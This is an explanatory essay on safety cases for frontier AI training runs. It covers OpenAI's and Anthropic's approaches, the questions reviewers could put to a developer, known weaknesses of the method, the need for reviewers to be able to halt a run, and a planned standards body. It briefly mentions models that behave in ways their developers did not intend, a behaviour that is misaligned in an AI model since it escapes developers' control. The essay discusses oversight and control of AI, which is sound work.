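OpenAI's safety cases would give reviewers the evidence while they could still stop the run. Anthropic, which has published sketches of such cases, says a full one could be hundreds of pages long and would ideally support an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

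For a training run, the reviewers could ask what the model might learn, who can access its checkpoints, and which event would make the team pause. Specific answers would be more useful than a general assurance that the company takes security seriously. If the company then connected the training machines to another network, it would have to revise its argument that the run is safe to account for the change.

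OpenAI's guidelines focus mainly on models that behave in ways their developers did not intend. They cover technical safeguards, working practices and investigations of such incidents. A safety case covering misuse would also need evidence about thieves and employees, including those senior enough to approve the run. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it cannot yet make them as rigorous as those used in aviation or nuclear power.

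Researchers had identified the main difficulties with safety cases before OpenAI adopted them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) warned that the methods were immature, that nobody knew how to assure the safety of more dangerous future systems, and that developers and regulators lacked the capacity to review the arguments. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) still found limitations in how AI researchers construct safety cases, and tried to address them with methods from other safety-critical industries. One of its examples covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers.

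A long document can make a weak conclusion look well supported. The company chooses the evidence and may know about problems that the reviewers do not think to ask about. The reviewers should be able to request new tests and question staff directly. They also need the training run to be stopped while they do this, since a model still in training may gain dangerous abilities before they finish reading.

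Common standards could make these reviews easier to compare. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a standards body by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Its independence will depend on who appoints its leaders and pays for its work. To stop a developer that disagrees, it would also need contracts or laws that make its decisions binding.
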